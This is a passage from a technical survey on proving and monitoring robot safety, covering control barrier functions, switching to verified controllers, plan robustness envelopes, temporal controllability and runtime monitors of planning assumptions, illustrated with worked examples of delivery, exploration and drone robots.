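Real robots cannot change speed instantly. To follow the limit in this example, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s has to slow at 1.5 m/s², which is possible on the dry floor but not on the wet one. Designers can account for this by subtracting the braking distance, so that h is the distance to the wall minus v²/2b. This version drops the half-metre gap, so the edge of the set is the last point at which the robot can stop before the wall. The condition then limits acceleration. With b at 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s may hold its speed at 2.06 metres from the wall,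 must slow at 0.67 m/s² or more at 1.56 metres, and must brake fully at 0.56 metres. The program calculates these figures from an assumed b, so if the floor has become slippery and b has not been updated, it may order full braking too late.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions* (2016) gives conditions under which a robot whose motion is disturbed still stays within a relaxed version of the original set. In the wall example, suppose a disturbance makes the robot move towards the wall up to 0.1 m/s faster than the program commands. The robot may cross the half-metre limit, but h then becomes negative and the program commands it to back away. At 10 centimetres past the limit, the commanded retreat cancels the disturbance, so the robot goes no further. The designers can allow for this by setting the limit 10 centimetres further from the wall, provided they know how large the disturbance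 can be.

The correction may conflict with the robot's task. In an experiment that Ames and colleagues describe, a small wheeled robot was meant to drive at a set speed behind another robot. The program could depart from that speed, but it always had to keep the robot from following too closely.

### Switching to a verified controller

Another approach leaves the commands alone until the robot gets close to the edge of its envelope, then replaces the whole controller. This is useful when the normal controller is a learned policy or commercial software that nobody can verify. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, combines a fast but unverified controller with a slower one that provably keeps the robot in a safe set. A decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and selects the controller.

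While the unverified controller is in control, the module calculates every state that the robot could reach within two monitoring periods, whatever commands it receives. If any of those states lies outside the safe set, the module switches to the verified controller. It switches back when the robot reaches a smaller, "safer" set, from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the safe set within two periods. The calculation has to cover all possible commands because the unverified controller could send any of them.

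Looking only one period ahead would not be enough. Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot is heading for the edge of the safe set at a steady 1.5 m/s, so it covers 15 centimetres per period. When the robot is 16 centimetres from the edge, the check passes because the robot will still be inside the set one period later. At the next check, the robot is 1 centimetre from the edge and the module triggers the switch. But the verified controller also runs only once per period, so it may not act for almost another 0.1 seconds, when the robot may be almost 14 centimetres outside the set.

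With a look-ahead of two periods, the module triggers the switch at any distance below 0.30 metres. In the worst case, the robot is just beyond 0.30 metres at one check and just beyond 0.15 metres at the next, which still leaves the verified controller a full period to take over. The edge in this example bounds an invariant set, so the robot still has room to brake on reaching it.

Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set if both controllers run at least once per monitoring period, the verified controller keeps the robot in the safe set indefinitely, and the "safer" set provides the two-period margin.

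The safe set can describe battery charge instead of position. Their drone hands control to a landing planner when two more periods of maximum battery use would leave too little charge to land from its maximum height. A similar calculation could replace the exploration robot's arbitrary 10% reserve with a justified one.

The team tested the framework on a simulated drone that patrolled a city. A tour of four points took 10 seconds with the unverified controller, which sometimes caused collisions, 24 seconds with the verified one, and 14 seconds when the framework switched between the two. In a longer test of 104 simulated hours, verified controllers took control 109 times and averted a potential failure, and the unverified ones were in control for more than 96% of the time.

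However, the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every case, the decision module had ordered the switch but the verified controller had not run in time. Desai and colleagues think that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent these crashes. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because the test system broke one of its conditions, but they show that safety can depend on software timing as well as on how the drone flies. The simulation was also easier than a real city, with known, stationary obstacles and no wind.

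When a robot has several safe sets, the verified controllers for those sets may call for different actions. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes two delivery robots with monitors for collisions, the boundary of their area and battery charge. The designers ranked the monitors in that order by hand. A robot with a low battery might therefore have to wait for the other robot to move before it can drive to its charger. A proof that it can always reach the charger in time would have to include this wait.

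### Monitoring an assumed obstacle speed

Most of these proofs assume a maximum speed for people or other obstacles. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) checked that assumption while a simulated service robot was driving. They first modelled the robot and its obstacles as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. The robot could be idle, accelerating, driving, braking or stopped. An obstacle approached it in the same lane and could move at any speed up to a maximum at each step.

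UPPAAL, a program that explores all possible runs of such a model, verified that the robot was always stationary when an obstacle was directly in front of it. This holds only if the obstacle never moves faster than the maximum speed the robot assumes. The team therefore added a monitor so that the robot braked if it observed a faster obstacle within a certain radius, called its reaction area.

In the tests, the robot always assumed that the obstacle's maximum speed was 0.2 m/s, while the researchers varied the real maximum and the radius. The monitor prevented collisions with some obstacles that were faster than the proof allowed, but the robot still collided when the obstacle was much too fast. It also collided when the radius was too small, even if the obstacle stayed within the assumed maximum speed.

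The separation formula explains both failures. Suppose the dry-floor robot from the table meets someone running at 3 m/s. The robot needs 3.7 metres to stop in time, so an alarm at 2.4 metres comes too late. A monitor can extend the range of speeds that the robot copes with, but designers still have to assume a second, higher speed limit to size the monitored area for people who break the first.

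The proof also covered a simpler setting than a hospital, since the model treated the robot and the obstacle as points and considered only obstacles ahead. The researchers then translated the model into Python by hand and left out the robot's ability to change lanes. Aniculaesei and colleagues acknowledge that such a translation needs verification too, because an error could make the program behave differently from the model.

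### The premises that remain

A proof about motion establishes that the robot keeps to its limit in every run of the model, including runs that nobody would have thought to test. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, it cannot establish that the model is realistic. For the dry-floor robot, the designers still have to check at least these four premises:

| Premise | Required value | Effect of an error |
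|---|---|---|
| Braking | At least 2 m/s² | At 1.6 m/s², the robot needs another 0.4 m |
| Latency, from sensing to braking | At most 0.2 s | Every extra 0.1 s adds 0.3 m |
| Detection range | Everyone within 2.4 m, plus allowances | If someone first becomes visible at 1 m, the robot must already be slower than 0.6 m/s |
| Person's speed | At most 1.6 m/s | Every extra 0.5 m/s adds 0.5 m |

Latency is easy to underestimate. Bricher and Müller measured it for several camera-based systems by flashing a lamp and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera took a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. They measured each system for five minutes, so their estimate of the maximum may miss rarer delays. The functional safety standards they cite require a validated worst case that also allows for hardware faults.

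Detection can fail even when a person is well within the sensor's nominal range. Podgorelec and colleagues tested their laser scanner with a robot arm that had to stop at least 0.2 metres from a person. The arm always stopped before contact, but it came closer than 0.2 metres in 3 of the 12 runs they measured. In two of these, the person approached with outstretched hands, which the scanner detected too late or not at all. The separation formula does not protect a hand that the scanner misses. The allowance C covers a limited reach, and somebody has to test whether the chosen value is large enough.

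A monitor can measure latency in every cycle and estimate the speed of everyone it detects. Braking performance is harder to monitor because it can be measured only when the robot brakes. If the robot slows at only 1 m/s² during a routine stop, it should immediately increase its separation distance from 2.4 to 4.1 metres or reduce its speed. Engineers can then trace the alarm to the braking rate assumed in the safety case.

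## Proofs about plans: how far reality may differ from the model

A proof about motion can show that a robot never drives into anyone, but the robot may still run out of charge before it reaches its goal. To rule that out, engineers need a proof about the whole plan. That proof relies on numbers in the planning model, such as the length of a drive, and the real numbers will differ. Engineers also want to know how large the differences can be before the plan stops working.

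### What a plan validator checks

A plan validator is a program that checks whether a plan is valid by stepping through it from the starting state. For each action, it checks that the action's conditions hold and applies the action's effects. At the end, it confirms that the plan has reached the goal. Some conditions must hold throughout an action. For example, a lift's door must stay closed while the lift is moving. The validator also rejects simultaneous actions that interfere with each other, such as one that opens a door just as another needs it closed.

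In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a validator that checked several thousand plans at an international planning competition. They later extended it to quantities that change continuously, which are harder to check. Suppose a robot with a solar panel must keep at least 10% of its charge, and its charge after t hours is 20 − 12t + 2t² percent. The charge is 20% at the start and after six hours, but only 2% after three. Checking the two ends would be enough if the charge changed in a straight line, but for a curve the validator has to work out whether the charge crosses the limit in between. This is difficult in general, so Howey and colleagues restrict the kinds of change that a model may contain.

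A newer validator, which Scala, Percassi and Vallati (2026) present in *PPS*, calculates the state only at fixed time steps. If a plan is invalid, the validator outputs the first action that cannot start and the goals that remain unmet. The user has to choose a short enough step, because the validator may miss a violation that begins and ends between two steps.

Engineers use a separate validator because it should be simpler than the planner, and therefore easier to inspect. But Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, point out that the rules for plans with durations are complicated and that planning languages contain ambiguities. They wrote the definition of a valid plan in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, and proved that their validator follows that definition. Such a proof makes the validator's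 verdict more trustworthy, but the validator still checks the plan only against the model.

### Plans with flexible timing

If a plan requires the exploration robot to reach D at exactly minute 60, arriving at minute 62 breaks the plan. Planners can avoid this by expressing the plan as a simple temporal network, which sets minimum and maximum gaps between time points (the starts and ends of actions). In the robot's looser plan, the first drive takes 60 to 80 minutes, and the second starts immediately afterwards and takes 120 to 150 minutes.

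Each constraint has the form tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ b, where tᵢ and tⱼ are time points and b is a number. A gap of 60 to 80 minutes requires two constraints:

end − start ≤ 80

start − end ≤ −60

A program can add up the constraints along a chain to find that the two drives together take 180 to 230 minutes. If a chain loops back to its starting point with a negative sum, no schedule can satisfy it. For example, a limit of 170 minutes for the whole trip gives 170 − 120 − 60 = −10. A network without such a loop has at least one possible schedule and is called consistent, as Hunsberger (2013) explains in *The Dynamic Controllability of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*.

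Consistency is a weak property, because the robot may follow any schedule that the network allows. Cashmore and colleagues therefore count a network plan as valid only if all its schedules are valid. A plan that allowed 60 to 100 minutes for the first drive and 120 to 190 for the second would be consistent but invalid, because its slowest run takes 290 minutes and the battery lasts only 250.

### The exploration robot's envelope

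Let x be the length of the first drive in minutes and y the length of the second. The plan's robustness envelope is the set of all pairs (x, y) for which the plan is valid:

60 ≤ x ≤ 100

y ≥ 120

x + y ≤ 250

The last condition comes from the battery, which drains 0.4% a minute and so lasts 100/0.4 = 250 minutes. Arriving with an empty battery counts as a success in this calculation.

The robot must also transmit its data within 200 minutes of collecting it, so y may not exceed 200. But the first drive takes at least 60 minutes, which leaves enough battery for at most 190 minutes of the second, so the deadline does not change the envelope. The deadline would start to matter if the battery drained more slowly than about 0.385% a minute, because the robot could then drive for more than 260 minutes.

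On a graph of x and y, the envelope is a four-sided region with corners at (60, 120), (100, 120), (100, 150) and (60, 190). Its sloping edge means that a delay on the first drive leaves less time for the second. A robot that reaches D at minute 60 can take up to 190 minutes to reach T, but one that arrives at minute 100 can take up to 150.

The battery's drain rate can be a parameter too. With planned maxima of 80 and 150 minutes, the slowest run takes 230 minutes. If r is the drain in percent per minute, the plan is valid when

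230r ≤ 100, or r ≤ 10/23 ≈ 0.435

The looser plan can therefore tolerate a drain about 9% higher than the model assumes. The fastest plan takes 180 minutes and tolerates up to 0.556% a minute. A drain of 0.45% a minute, which was harmless for the fastest plan, is outside the looser plan's envelope. At that rate, the robot would stop about eight minutes before reaching T on the slowest run. By allowing for longer drives, the designers have left less margin for a poor battery.

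### Why an exact envelope is expensive

Two drives and a battery are simple enough to work out by hand, but a real plan may have dozens of actions that affect one another. Cashmore and colleagues translate the problem into a logical formula. In the version below, T stands for the plan's timing constraints, E for the effects of its actions, and P for everything the plan has to achieve, including the conditions of each action and the goal. X stands for all the unknowns other than the chosen parameters, such as the time of each event and the state after it. The envelope consists of the parameter values that satisfy

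∃X (T ∧ E) ∧ ∀X ((T ∧ E) → P)

The first half requires at least one run to fit the timing and the effects, and the second requires every such run to meet all the conditions and reach the goal. Without the first half, an impossible plan would count as valid, since it has no runs that could fail.

This formula defines the envelope but still contains the unknowns X. A program has to eliminate them to obtain a usable condition such as x + y ≤ 250. Suppose the robot leaves D at time t, no earlier than its arrival at x, and must reach T by minute 250. A suitable t exists exactly when x + y ≤ 250, so the program can drop t. It obtains this condition by combining one lower bound on t with one upper bound.

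The textbook method combines every lower bound with every upper bound, so a larger problem with eight of each produces 64 new conditions. If the conditions always divide evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next unknown, eliminating a second unknown gives 1,024 conditions and eliminating a third gives 262,144. In the worst case, the computation needed for elimination is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so the exponent itself grows exponentially. Cashmore and colleagues used a different elimination technique but had the same difficulty. On six problems about refuelling a generator, their program could not compute the envelope for four parameters within 30 minutes.

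### Growing a rectangle inside the envelope

In *Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* (2021), Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues avoid most of this computation by looking for a simpler region inside the envelope. They give each parameter its own interval, independent of the others. With two parameters, the intervals form a rectangle.

The algorithm starts from the single point in the original plan and tries to move one side of the rectangle outwards. A logic solver then searches the larger rectangle for a value that would make the plan fail. The algorithm keeps the change if the solver finds no such value and undoes it otherwise. Once a parameter can move neither up nor down, the algorithm halves the step for that parameter.

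For the exploration robot, the starting point is (60, 120), and the first steps can be as long as the drives themselves:

1. The algorithm tries to raise the maximum for the first drive from 60 to 120 minutes, which breaks the limit of 100. It cannot lower the minimum either, because the drive takes at least 60 minutes. It halves the step to 30.
2. It raises the maximum to 90. The slowest run now takes 90 + 120 = 210 minutes, so the change stands.
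3. It turns to the second drive. Steps of 120 and 60 minutes both fail, since even the smaller one gives 90 + 180 = 270. A step of 30 gives 90 + 150 = 240, which is acceptable.

With a precision of one minute, the algorithm can return a range of 60 to 97.5 minutes for the first drive and 120 to about 152 minutes for the second. If it starts with the second drive, it can return 60 to 67.5 minutes for the first and 120 to about 182 for the second. Designers can influence the result by giving some parameters larger initial steps. They can also stop the algorithm early, because every rectangle it keeps lies inside the envelope. On a set of delivery problems with up to 33 parameters, this method solved 15 problems and the exact method solved 3.

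The rectangle is easier to compute and use, but it leaves out some values that would work. Two possible rectangles for the exploration robot show how much the choice matters:

| First drive | Second drive | Sum of the interval widths | Share of the envelope's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 100 min | 120 to 150 min | 40 + 30 = 70 min | 60% |
| Exactly 60 min | 120 to 190 min | 0 + 70 = 70 min | 0% |

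Neither rectangle can grow without leaving the envelope. One criterion that Cashmore and colleagues suggest for choosing between rectangles is the largest sum of widths, but both sums here are 70 minutes. The second rectangle is nevertheless useless for a robot that sometimes takes 61 minutes to reach D.

Even the first rectangle excludes 40% of the envelope, and no rectangle covers more than about 61%. Suppose the robot takes 65 minutes to reach D and 180 to reach T. It arrives with 2% of its charge left, so the plan succeeds, but the second drive is outside its interval. The exact envelope allows up to 185 minutes for that drive, because the first one was quick.

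### Continuing or replanning

The executor compares each measured value with its interval. With the first rectangle, a robot that reaches D at minute 85 continues with the same plan. If it has not reached T within 150 minutes of leaving D, the executor calls for a new plan because the proof no longer covers the old one, even though the old one might still succeed.

A common alternative allows every action the same percentage of deviation. For planned drives of 60 and 120 minutes, a tolerance of 10% would trigger replanning at minute 66, although the robot could arrive at D as late as minute 100. A tolerance of 60% would permit drives of 96 and 192 minutes, a total of 288, and the battery would run out on the way. In simulated deliveries, the executor that used rectangles completed more tasks than any version with a fixed tolerance.

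The executor needs a way to measure every parameter, directly or indirectly. It can time a drive with a clock and estimate the drain rate from the battery gauge. If the gauge is wrong, the executor may continue with a plan that has already left its envelope.

### Modelling uncertain durations in advance

Another approach models the uncertainty before the robot starts. Engineers give a range for each duration the robot cannot control, then check whether the robot can meet every time constraint wherever the durations fall within those ranges. The network of time constraints is strongly controllable if one fixed schedule for the robot's own decisions always works, and dynamically controllable if the robot can always succeed by basing each decision on what has happened so far.

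A small example adapted from Hunsberger's tutorial shows the difference. A drive takes between two and nine minutes, and the robot must switch on its radio no more than five minutes before it arrives and no later than one minute after. A fixed schedule would have to switch the radio on at minute 4 or later to allow for a nine-minute drive, but by minute 3 to allow for a two-minute drive. No fixed time works, so the network is not strongly controllable. But if the robot arrives before minute 4, it can switch the radio on one minute after arrival, and otherwise it can switch it on at minute 4. This rule works for every length of drive, so the network is dynamically controllable.

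Morris, Muscettola and Vidal found in 2001 that dynamic controllability is tractable to check, which was unexpected. According to Hunsberger, by 2013 the best algorithm's running time grew with the fourth power of the number of time points, far more slowly than the time needed for exact envelopes. Schedulers can also use dynamic controllability to set deadlines. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) sets each factory job's deadline by adding an allowance to the job's shortest total time. The allowance equals the largest total overrun of any job. If it were smaller, at least one job could finish late.

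To check controllability, engineers start with the ranges and test whether the robot can cope with them. If it cannot, as would be the case for drives of up to 100 and 190 minutes on one charge, they have to change the ranges or the plan. To compute a robustness envelope, they start with a plan made for one set of values and find which other values it tolerates. They can do this without first estimating how long a drive might take, but they may find that the plan tolerates very little. A planner that accounted for the uncertainty could have looked for a different plan.

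### Choosing actions after unexpected observations

Envelopes and controllability deal with numbers such as durations, so they do not help when a fact differs from what the planner expected. In an example from *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* (Lima, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020), two robots have to meet at a machine, switch it on, collect an item and deliver it. When the first robot arrives, the machine is already on. The robots could skip switching it on, but an ordinary executor might treat the mismatch as a failure and replan.

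Lima and colleagues first remove the links that force one action to wait for another to make its conditions true. They keep the limits on durations and the rules that prevent actions from interfering with each other. Before each step, their program lists every order of the remaining actions that would reach the goal from the current state, including orders that leave some actions out. For each order, it multiplies the probabilities that each action's conditions hold, then carries out the first step of the order with the highest result.

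Suppose the sensors give a 90% probability that the machine is on, and everything else is certain. An order of actions that begins with switching the machine on has a 10% chance of success, because it requires the machine to be off. An order that begins with loading has a 90% chance, so the robots start loading.

The number of orders can grow factorially, so ten actions with no constraints can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. In practice, constraints rule out most orders, and the program took less than 10 seconds on every plan tested, the largest with 128 starts and ends of actions. In simulated deliveries with deadlines, it replanned an average of 0.7 times per successful task, compared with 2.9 for an executor that replanned only after failures. However, it completed 91% of the tasks, compared with the other executor's 97%, because the extra computation sometimes made a delivery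 late. The method also gives no guarantee like that of an envelope, because it picks the most promising order even if that order may fail.

### When a robustness envelope is also a safety envelope

A robustness envelope guarantees that the plan succeeds in the model. It is a safety envelope only if the model includes the safety constraints and the chosen parameters are the ones that vary in reality.

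The exploration robot's envelope does not meet the first condition. Suppose the robot takes 100 minutes to reach D and then gets stuck on the way to T with its wheels still turning. The executor raises the alarm 150 minutes into the second drive, just as the battery runs out, so the robot has no charge left for a fallback. The sets used in motion proofs avoid this problem because a robot at the edge of such a set can still brake.

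The designers can correct this by adding the 10% reserve to the model. The battery condition becomes x + y ≤ 225, which halves the area of the envelope. The looser plan is no longer valid because its slowest run takes 230 minutes. The designers would have to reduce one of its maxima by five minutes. At the edge of the new envelope, the robot has enough charge to drive for another 25 minutes. Whether that is enough for a fallback depends on where the robot might be then.

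The second condition fails if the designers treat the two durations as parameters but leave the drain rate fixed at 0.4%. The proof is correct for that rate, but if the drain is really 0.6%, as in the earlier battery-gauge example, the robot stops at about minute 167 with both drives still within their intervals. If the robot reached D at minute 60, an executor that checks only the durations raises no alarm until minute 210, 43 minutes after the robot stopped.

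Even a plan with the right durations may be impossible for the hardware to carry out. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that must complete two jobs of 20 time units each within 50 units. One component needs to cool after each job, but the planning model leaves this out. A plan that starts the second job one unit after the first ends is valid in the model, but the machine cannot carry it out. If the machine waits for the component to cool by itself, which takes 10 units, it finishes too late. A separate cooling action takes only two units and solves the problem, but it has no effect in the planning model, so an ordinary planner would not normally include it.

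Panjkovic and colleagues therefore add a second, more detailed model of the machine. A planner proposes a plan, and a verification program checks it against the machine's possible behaviours, up to a set number of steps. If no choice of timing could make the plan's sequence of actions safe, the planner rules out the part that fails and tries again. This method solved 130 of the test problems, while a method that put both models into one large formula solved 87. The designers still have to know that the component heats up before they can include the heating in either model.

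## Proofs about monitors: which failed assumptions can be detected

A proof that a plan will succeed holds only while the plan's assumptions are true, so the robot has to check them as it works. It cannot check everything, because sensing takes time and energy, nor does it need to, because many false assumptions do no harm. Designers therefore need to know which facts the plan depends on at each moment, and whether the robot's sensors can detect that one has become false.

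### Working backwards from the goal

Planning researchers find the relevant facts by regression, working out what must hold before an action for a given fact to hold after it. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, give the rule for actions that only add and remove facts. If the action adds the required fact, the fact need not hold beforehand. If the action removes it, no starting state can make the fact hold afterwards. Otherwise the fact must already be true. A program adds the action's preconditions to the result, then repeats the calculation for the preceding action.

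Suppose the exploration robot has reached D and has three actions left: collect data, drive to T and transmit. In a simple model, collecting requires a working instrument, driving requires a clear route and transmitting requires a working radio. The program starts from the goal, which is that the robot has transmitted the data, and works backwards:

1. Just before it transmits, the robot must be at T with the data and a working radio.
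2. Just before the drive, it must be at D with the data, a working radio and a clear route. The program drops "at T" from the list because the drive will take the robot there.
3. Just before it collects the data, it must be at D with a working instrument, a working radio and a clear route.

The monitor checks only the facts on the current list. If the instrument breaks during the drive, the monitor raises no alarm, because no remaining action uses it. If the radio breaks while the robot is still collecting data, the monitor raises an alarm at least two hours before the robot would have used the radio.

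Fritz and McIlraith proved that an executor of the kind Fikes described in 1971 continues with an action exactly when the rest of the plan, starting from that action, would still succeed. However, the proof assumes that the robot's actual state is known and that the planning model describes the actions correctly.

A plan may also remain valid but stop being the best one, for instance when a blocked shortcut to T becomes passable. Fritz and McIlraith extended regression to cover this. For each step, their program stores the alternatives the planner considered and the facts that determine their cost. When something changes, it re-evaluates only what the change affects, which in their simulations was on average about a hundred times faster than replanning. A plan that passes this check is still optimal, but one that fails may be optimal too, and finding out requires further planning.

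### Triangle tables and causal links

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored these conditions in what they called a triangle table. They used it for Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's box-pushing robot. Each row lists what one action needs, and the columns show where those facts come from. For the exploration robot, the table would look like this:

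| | True at the start | Added by collecting | Added by driving | Added by transmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting needs | At D, instrument works | | | |
| Driving needs | At D, route clear | | | |
| Transmitting needs | Radio works | Has data | At T | |
| The goal needs | | | | Data transmitted |

To find what must hold before the drive, the executor reads only the columns to the left of "Added by driving", in the driving row and the rows below it. These entries require the robot to be at D with a clear route, a working radio and the data, as in step 2 above.

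This layout saves computation because one entry can apply to several points in the plan. "Radio works" is on the lists for all three actions, so if it is false, the executor can rule out all three with a single check and request a new plan. In Fikes's version, the planner then tries to reach any of the listed sets of conditions instead of planning all the way to the goal. One or two extra steps may be enough to return the robot to its original plan.

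The 1972 version also replaced particular objects with variables. In an imaginary example, a robot has to push a box to a window and climb on the box to close the window. If the robot finds a different box already under the window, the executor uses that one and skips the push.

A triangle table requires a fixed order of actions, but a plan with flexible timing may leave the order open. *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems* (Levine, 2012) describes Pike, an executor for such plans. Pike monitors causal links, each of which records that one action supplies a fact that a later action needs. For example, a robot must collect data before it can transmit them, so Pike would check that the robot still has the data from the end of collection to the start of transmission. Sometimes two actions can supply the same fact and either might finish last. Pike then keeps both links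 as candidates and, during execution, monitors the one whose supplier finished last.

Levine uses a block-stacking robot to show the benefit of monitoring links continuously. The robot has 20 seconds to stack block 2 on block 3 and block 1 on block 2. After 6.5 seconds, block 2 falls off. The next action is to pick up block 1, so an executor that checks each action's preconditions only immediately before that action would not discover the problem until 11 seconds, with block 1 already in the gripper. The robot would then have to put block 1 down and rebuild the stack, finishing after 26 seconds. An executor that monitors the link would react as soon as block 2 fell, and the robot would finish after 18.5 seconds.

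Pike raises an alarm exactly when the plan can no longer succeed as predicted. The prediction assumes that every remaining action will have its intended effect and that nothing will interfere. A plan may therefore pass the check and still fail later. It may also recover by luck after an alarm, for example if a passer-by puts a fallen block back.

Checking may also take more time than it saves. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats each check as a decision and weighs the resources it uses against the chance that the result would change the plan. Suppose the hospital delivery robot needs 10 seconds to check whether a side corridor is blocked, and would lose two minutes if it drove into a blockage. If the corridor is blocked one time in 20, the check avoids an average delay of only 6 seconds and isn't worth making, but it becomes worthwhile if the corridor is blocked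 one time in five, when the average delay avoided is 24 seconds.

### Failures that leave no trace

The monitors described so far can find out whether a fact is true. *Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains* (Albore and Bertoli, 2004) studies robots that cannot observe everything and whose planner makes assumptions to keep the planning problem manageable. Albore and Bertoli point out that, in general, such a robot cannot decide during execution whether an assumption has failed in a way that endangers the plan. Whether it can do so depends on the actions in the plan.

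Suppose the exploration robot has to bring soil from D to T in a sealed container, and the planner assumes that the scoop always picks up enough soil. One plan is to scoop, seal the container, drive and deliver. Another plan includes weighing the container before sealing it. The robot would observe the following:

| Plan | Scoop picks up soil | Scoop comes up empty |
|---|---|---|
| Without weighing | Container sealed, robot at T, container delivered | Container sealed, robot at T, container delivered |
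| With weighing | Container heavy enough, then as above | Container too light |

Without weighing, both cases produce the same observations, so no monitor can tell them apart. With weighing, the monitor raises an alarm at D and the robot can scoop again. Weighing the container at T would also reveal the failure, but only after a drive of at least two hours.

Albore and Bertoli call an assumption-based plan safe if it succeeds whenever the assumption holds and a monitor can detect every failure of the assumption that endangers success. Harmless failures can go undetected. For instance, if the container already holds enough soil from an earlier stop, an empty scoop does no damage and the robot has no reason to replan. "Safe" here refers only to the plan's success, so a safe plan may still drive the robot into someone.

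Albore and Bertoli extended a planner so that it produces only safe plans. In their experiments, this kept replanning to a minimum without making planning much less efficient. But a safe plan may not exist. If the exploration robot has no scale or other way to detect the soil, its designers have to add a sensor or stop relying on the assumption.

A monitor can sometimes infer conditions that its sensors do not measure. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, give the monitor a model of the system, which it uses to reason about hidden conditions and future behaviour. If a model of the exploration robot specified how much more current the arm's motor draws when lifting a full container, the monitor could detect an empty one without a scale. Its verdict would then depend on the model, and if the model did not account for wear,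 a worn motor that draws extra current could make an empty container look full.

### Guarantees that depend on the environment

Some robots follow a strategy that a program has computed from a specification of the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees about the robot

The program treats the task as a game in which the environment may do anything the assumptions allow. If it finds a strategy, a robot that follows the strategy will meet its guarantees against every such environment. If no strategy exists, it reports that the specification is unrealisable.

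*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) gives an example with four regions: Assembly, Aisle, Walkway and Loading. A robot has to get from Assembly to Loading without ever being in the same region as an obstacle. Its only skill for this takes it through the Aisle. The obstacle is in the Walkway, and the user has supplied the assumption that it never moves, so the computed strategy is to drive through the Aisle.

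Before the robot has left Assembly, the obstacle moves into the Aisle, which makes an assumption false. An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so the robot now satisfies its specification whatever it does, even if it drives into the obstacle. The proof was correct, but it no longer guarantees anything. A strategy could also satisfy the specification by making an assumption false, and some researchers have developed methods to exclude such strategies.

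To detect the violation, Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor compares three things at each step: the previous state, the skill in progress and the new state. One of the assumptions it checks is

obstacle in the Walkway now → obstacle in the Walkway at the next step

The obstacle was in the Walkway and is now in the Aisle, so the formula is false and the monitor stops the skill.

The monitor can check this assumption because it is about what always happens, and a single step can prove it false. No finite record can disprove an assumption about what happens eventually. For example, if the user assumed that the obstacle would always leave the Aisle sooner or later, an obstacle that has stayed for an hour might still leave in the next minute. The monitor of Meng and Kress-Gazit covers only assumptions that a single step can violate. Designers can make the others checkable by adding a deadline, such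 as five minutes, but they then have to justify the deadline.

### Relaxing the assumption and finding a new skill

After an alarm, Meng and Kress-Gazit's program tries to restore the guarantee in three stages. It first relaxes the violated assumption by adding the observed step as an exception:

original assumption OR exactly the step just observed

The new specification allows the obstacle to move from the Walkway to the Aisle while the robot is using this skill in Assembly. The program then tries to compute a strategy from the current state. It fails because the robot's only skill leads through the blocked Aisle.

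The program then searches for a skill that would make the task possible. It changes the start and end conditions of existing skills at random and keeps the changes that let the robot complete the task from more states. In the example, it finds a skill that leads from Assembly through the Walkway to Loading. This skill is only a description, so a motion planner must check whether the robot can make the move. If the robot cannot, the program excludes that skill and continues the search.

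Finally, the program computes a new strategy and a new monitor from the revised specification, and the robot drives through the Walkway. An earlier method would have prompted the user to assume that the obstacle would leave the Aisle from time to time, and the robot would have waited.

The program can also relax assumptions about the robot itself. If a skill is supposed to end in Loading but ends in the Aisle even once, the revised model includes both outcomes, and the new strategy has to work for either.

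The restored guarantee still depends on the obstacle staying in one place. The new specification assumes that it will remain in the Aisle, even though it has just moved. If it returns to the Walkway while the robot is there, the robot has already broken its safety requirement by being in the same region. Meng and Kress-Gazit acknowledge that no new skill can repair such a state. A designer who expected the obstacle to keep moving would need a weaker assumption from the start, such as a maximum speed, and perhaps a larger separation.

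Their method also cannot repair a fault in the software that carries out the skills. If the robot cannot locate itself reliably in the Walkway, a new route through it will not help. The robot needs somewhere safe to wait during the search for new skills, which took about 11 to 95 seconds in a demonstration with a mobile manipulator.

### How a mission fails silently

In the blocked-aisle example, the failed assumption is part of the specification, so the monitor can check it directly. Implicit assumptions are harder to monitor because they concern the relation between the model and the world. Zudaire and colleagues set out this relation as a chain of three implications:

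1. If the real-world assumptions hold, the model's assumptions hold.
2. If the model's assumptions hold, the robot achieves the model's goals.
3. If the robot achieves the model's goals, it achieves the real goals.

Together, these three implications imply that the robot achieves its real goals whenever the real-world assumptions hold. The planning program proves only the second, so the designers have to justify the other two. The mission can fail if either of those is false.

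Suppose the search drone's camera can detect a person up to 10 metres away, measured along the ground, and the drone may be up to 2 metres from its target point when it takes a picture. The designers place the target points so that every spot in the search area is within 8 metres of one. Any person in the area is then at most 8 + 2 = 10 metres from the drone when it visits the nearest point. In the model, the goal is to find the person or visit every target point.

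Now suppose that wind pushes the drone 3 metres off a target point, but the navigation software still reports that it has arrived. A person 8 metres from the point, on the opposite side from the drone, is 11 metres from the drone, so the camera misses them. The drone visits the remaining points and reports that it found nobody. It has achieved the model's goal, and no event in the model has gone wrong. The third implication has failed because the drone was further off target than the designers assumed.

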